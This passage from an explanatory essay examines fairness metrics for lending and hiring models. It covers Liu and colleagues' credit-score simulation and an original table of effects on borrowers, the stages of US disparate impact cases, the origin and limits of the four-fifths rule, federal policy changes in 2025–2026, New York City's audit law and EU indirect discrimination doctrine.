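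*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* contains a similar objection. Error rates are averages over everyone with a given label, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on how many easy and hard cases each group contains. Two groups held to the same standard can therefore have different error rates. The paper favours setting one threshold based on the costs and benefits of the decision and applying it to everyone.

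In the coin example, nobody could make better predictions about the people in room B, because each coin's true chance is already known. But a lender with worse data on one group could often improve its predictions by collecting more. An error-rate gap is then evidence that the lender has let that group bear the consequences of the lender's poor data, although the gap alone does not prove unfairness. Hedden's argument rules out equalised odds as a definition of fairness, but an auditor can still use the metric to find people for whom a model works badly.

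### When a fairness rule leaves borrowers worse off

All these positions concern the decision itself. Liu, Dean and colleagues studied what happens to borrowers afterwards. In their model, a bank lends to people with high enough credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. The researchers calculate the average change in score across a group, counting zero for people who get no loan.

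In the simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. If q is a borrower's chance of repaying, then:

expected change in score = 75q − 150(1 − q)

A borrower's score rises on average when q, the chance of repayment, is above about 67%. A bank that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one breaks even at 80%, so it refuses people between 67% and 80% whose scores would rise on average if they got loans. Lending to more of a disadvantaged group first raises the group's average score, because the bank reaches these people. Once it lends to people below 67%, the new borrowers' scores fall on average, and with enough of this lending the group ends up with a lower average score than if nobody in it had borrowed.

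Where a fairness rule puts the bank on this curve depends on the groups. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank lends only where borrowers gain on average, so a bank free to maximise profit never lowers a group's average score. They then proved several results:

- Either rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average score by more than unconstrained lending does.
- Equal selection can lower the group's average score if the group is a small enough share of the population. The bank earns most of its profit from the larger group, so it keeps the shared lending rate near the level that suits that group. The result requires that lending to the disadvantaged group at that level would do harm.
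- Equal opportunity can do the same if matching the larger group's TPR requires lending to too many people who are likely to default.
- Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens if the unconstrained bank already approves a larger share of its good borrowers than of the other group's, despite approving a smaller share of the group overall. Equal selection never reduces lending to the group with the lower selection rate.

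Neither rule is always safer, but equal opportunity is safer under three conditions: the two groups' scores have the same distribution apart from a shift, the chance of repayment rises in a straight line with the score, and lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average score would help that group. Under these conditions, equal opportunity improves the disadvantaged group's scores whenever equal selection does, and for some relative sizes of the two groups, only equal opportunity improves them.

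The researchers tested the theory on the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and white people and setting the Black share of the population at 18%. When a bad loan cost four times what a good one earned, equal selection lowered Black people's average score. Equal opportunity and maximum profit had about the same effect on that score, and neither lowered it. When a bad loan cost ten times what a good one earned, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the rules did harm.

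The lender from the worked example shows how the damage arises. The next table is an original calculation using the same score changes. The lender meets each rule by approving a random selection of the people in group B it had refused.

| Rule | Loans to group B | Repaid | Defaulted | Average change in group B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 62 | 18 | +9.8 points |
| Four-fifths rule | 90 | 63–64 | 26–27 | +3.9 points |
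| Equal opportunity | 93 | 64 | 29 | +2.0 points |
| Demographic parity | 112 | 67 | 45 | −8.9 points |

Only 15% of the refused applicants would repay, so each additional loan lowers the average. Parity leaves group B worse off than if none of its members had received a loan. A lender with a detailed score could choose the refused applicants most likely to repay and do less harm.

If biased measurement leads a bank to underestimate a group's ability to repay, the bank starts by lending that group too little, so a rule that raises lending is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also propose an alternative to both rules, in which the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. That requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers. The simulation's gains of 75 points and losses of 150 are assumptions, and a credit score leaves out much of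 what a loan can do for a family. But the study gives lenders a reason to work out, before adopting either metric, what would happen to the additional people they would approve.

### The stages of a US disparate impact case

Legal duties can narrow the choice further. In the United States, the main employment discrimination law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer's requirement that workers have a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both criteria excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that Title VII could prohibit such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

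Congress wrote a version of this doctrine into the statute in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on legal questions, sets out three steps. The worker has the burden of proof at the first and third, and the employer at the second.

First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that non-white people held most of the cannery jobs and white people held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court ruled that such figures were not enough, because many innocent causes could produce them. The workers had to identify the practice responsible. With a hiring model, that practice might be the model together with the employer's cut-off score.

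Evidence at this step normally compares selection rates. It rarely includes error rates, because the employer has no outcome data for the people it rejected. The result can depend on the choice of comparison group. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. A court might compare their number with the number of women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City.

Second, the employer can defend the practice by demonstrating that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The strength of this defence depends partly on the label the model predicts. An employer whose model predicts sales can argue that making sales is the job, but one whose model predicts ratings given by biased managers has a weaker defence, even if the predictions are accurate.

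Third, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that works as well and has less disparate impact. Raghavan and Kim note that few cases succeed this way. Searches that take little compute could make such alternatives easier to find among equally accurate models.

An employer can't simply correct a low ratio by treating groups differently. When white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam in New Haven, Connecticut, the city discarded the results for fear of a disparate impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would lose such a claim. Title VII also prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex. Separate thresholds, which made both metrics much easier to satisfy in the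 mitigation experiments, are therefore legally risky in US hiring. Raghavan and Kim report that many developers avoid using group membership in predictions for this reason. Some use it only during training, to choose among models that don't take it as an input.

### Why a ratio of 0.8 is not a legal test

The disparate impact ratio corresponds to part of the first step, and courts don't treat 0.8 as decisive even there. The Supreme Court has called the four-fifths rule no more than a "rule of thumb". Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which some appeals courts accepted a ratio below 0.8 as enough to require a defence from the employer, while others rejected such ratios in small samples or let claims proceed with ratios above 0.8. The agencies that issued the Uniform Guidelines also said the rule was not meant to resolve individual complaints.

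The 80% threshold began as a compromise. Watkins and colleagues found no official justification for it, but they quote an account of the California panel that drew up the rule, in which one camp wanted 70% and another wanted 90%. The panel also wanted a proper statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not be expected to carry one out, so the ratio served as a first filter. At the federal level, it helped an agency with up to 80,000 investigations a year decide where to look. Statistical software has since removed much of the need for such a filter, and the Labor Department's office for federal contractors no longer mentions the rule in its compliance manual.

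Watkins and colleagues accuse computer scientists of "epistemic trespassing", which means passing judgement in a field where they lack expertise. A software library that labels a ratio "disparate impact" can lead users to think they have applied the law, when they have skipped the causal link, the employer's defence and the search for alternatives. The four-fifths rule also doesn't carry over from employment to other fields. The main federal regulations on fair lending don't mention it, so a bank that reports a ratio of 0.82 has met a threshold that those regulations don't set.

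Raghavan and Kim are more worried about what happens when developers treat the selection-rate ratio as a target. Employment-test vendors often check selection rates, remove inputs that cause a large gap, and rebuild the model until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but it can also be a way to keep a plaintiff from getting past the first step of a disparate impact case. A developer could also add well-qualified minority applicants to the test data, which would raise the measured ratio without changing anything for real applicants.

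Whether a model passes a fairness test also depends on how an employer uses its scores. A model might select equal shares of two groups at one cut-off and very unequal shares at a higher one. If recruiters then call people in order of rank, a group can pass the screening stage at an equal rate and still get fewer interviews.

Raghavan and Kim would keep tests of selection rates, which give courts a reasonable place to start. They also want developers to check before deployment, while labelled data are available, whether scores mean the same thing in each group and whether predictions are equally accurate. Those checks are closer to equalised odds than to the four-fifths rule, and they depend on sound labels.

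### US policy since April 2025

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this area of law. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which instructed them to stop enforcing disparate impact liability as far as possible and to remove it from their regulations. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal funds. The Education Department rescinded its rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority.

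The change most relevant to the four-fifths rule is the Office of Legal Counsel opinion issued on 9 June 2026 at the request of the EEOC's chair. It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The opinion argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so employers who fear liability will make decisions based on race to balance their numbers. On this view, a disparate impact matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

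The opinion would change all three steps of a disparate impact case. Workers would need strong evidence from the start that the practice itself caused the disparity. Employers would only have to show that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related by default. Workers who proposed an alternative would need specific evidence that it was available and equally effective.

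The opinion also finds the EEOC's current rules on validation studies unlawful. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example by showing that scores relate to performance. Without that requirement, employers would have less reason to examine their labels, and weak labels allow equalised odds to hide bias.

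The disparate-impact doctrine is still in the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law. Courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but it does not bind them. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the US law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that former agency leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped checking its selection rates because federal agencies had lost interest could still lose a private lawsuit.

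The EEOC has continued to withdraw guidance. On 30 June it rescinded material that was nearly 40 years old. In October it voted to drop its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The law firm Seyfarth describes a two-to-one vote to propose ending the reports in which employers give the demographic make-up of their staff. Without those reports, outsiders would find it harder to notice an unusual pattern at a particular firm.

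The planned rescission of the Uniform Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's regulations, but the rule could remain in the Labor Department's. Four agencies issued the Guidelines together, and the Labor Department has its own copy, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 16 June 2026 (*Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 1978).

### New York City's audit law

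Some local rules rely on selection rates regardless of federal policy. One is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit.

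The summary must include:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data;
- the number of applicants in each category of sex, of race or ethnicity, and of the two combined, and the number whose category is unknown;
- each category's selection rate, or its "scoring rate" if the tool gives scores;
- each category's impact ratio, which is its rate divided by that of the category with the highest rate.

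The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit by scoring below 0.8. The law also doesn't require error rates, labels or evidence that the tool predicts job performance. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone bring a discrimination claim.

The scoring rate is the share of a category who score above the median for everyone in the data. This makes tools comparable, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.85. An employer that interviewed only the top 5% of applicants would select about 6% of the first group and 4% of the second,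 a ratio of 0.66.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines it as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of a given racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives apply the same test to sex and, in employment, to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. A claimant does not have to prove intent. Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other party must prove that there was none.

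The EU directives contain no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a UK rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said this did not appear to be a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. National courts also have to judge whether the figures cover enough people to be meaningful.

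Evidence about accuracy can help meet the requirement that a practice be necessary. A bank could argue that its model predicts repayment well and makes similar mistakes about every group. A court could still ask whether repayment data from past borrowers were a sound basis for the model, and whether a less harmful model would have served the same aim. An employer accused in Europe therefore faces much the same questions as one in the United States under the traditional reading of Title VII, and stricter questions than under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading.

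### What equalised odds proves in a discrimination case

The first question in a US disparate impact case is whether selection rates differ substantially between groups, and they can do so even when a model satisfies equalised odds. The earlier model, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, selected 56% of one group and 44% of the other, a ratio of 0.79. If an employer used such a model on 200 applicants from each group, the 12-point difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A plaintiff could use those figures to require the employer to justify the model.

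Equal error rates can help with that justification, because they show that the model misses the same share of people recorded as good workers in each group. But the employer mainly has to show that the predictions relate to the job, and equalised odds is no evidence of that, since a coin toss would also satisfy it. If the labels came from biased managers, a plaintiff could argue that the model had equal error rates only because it repeated the managers' mistakes.

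A small gap in error rates also does not show that the employer has looked for alternatives. Another model might predict as well and select more people from the disadvantaged group, even if its error rates were slightly less equal. An employer that chose its model only for equal error rates would not have looked for that model.

The way a team reaches equalised odds can itself create a legal problem. If the team set a lower cut-off for one race, the audit would show a smaller gap in error rates, but it would also show that the employer had judged applicants differently because of their race.
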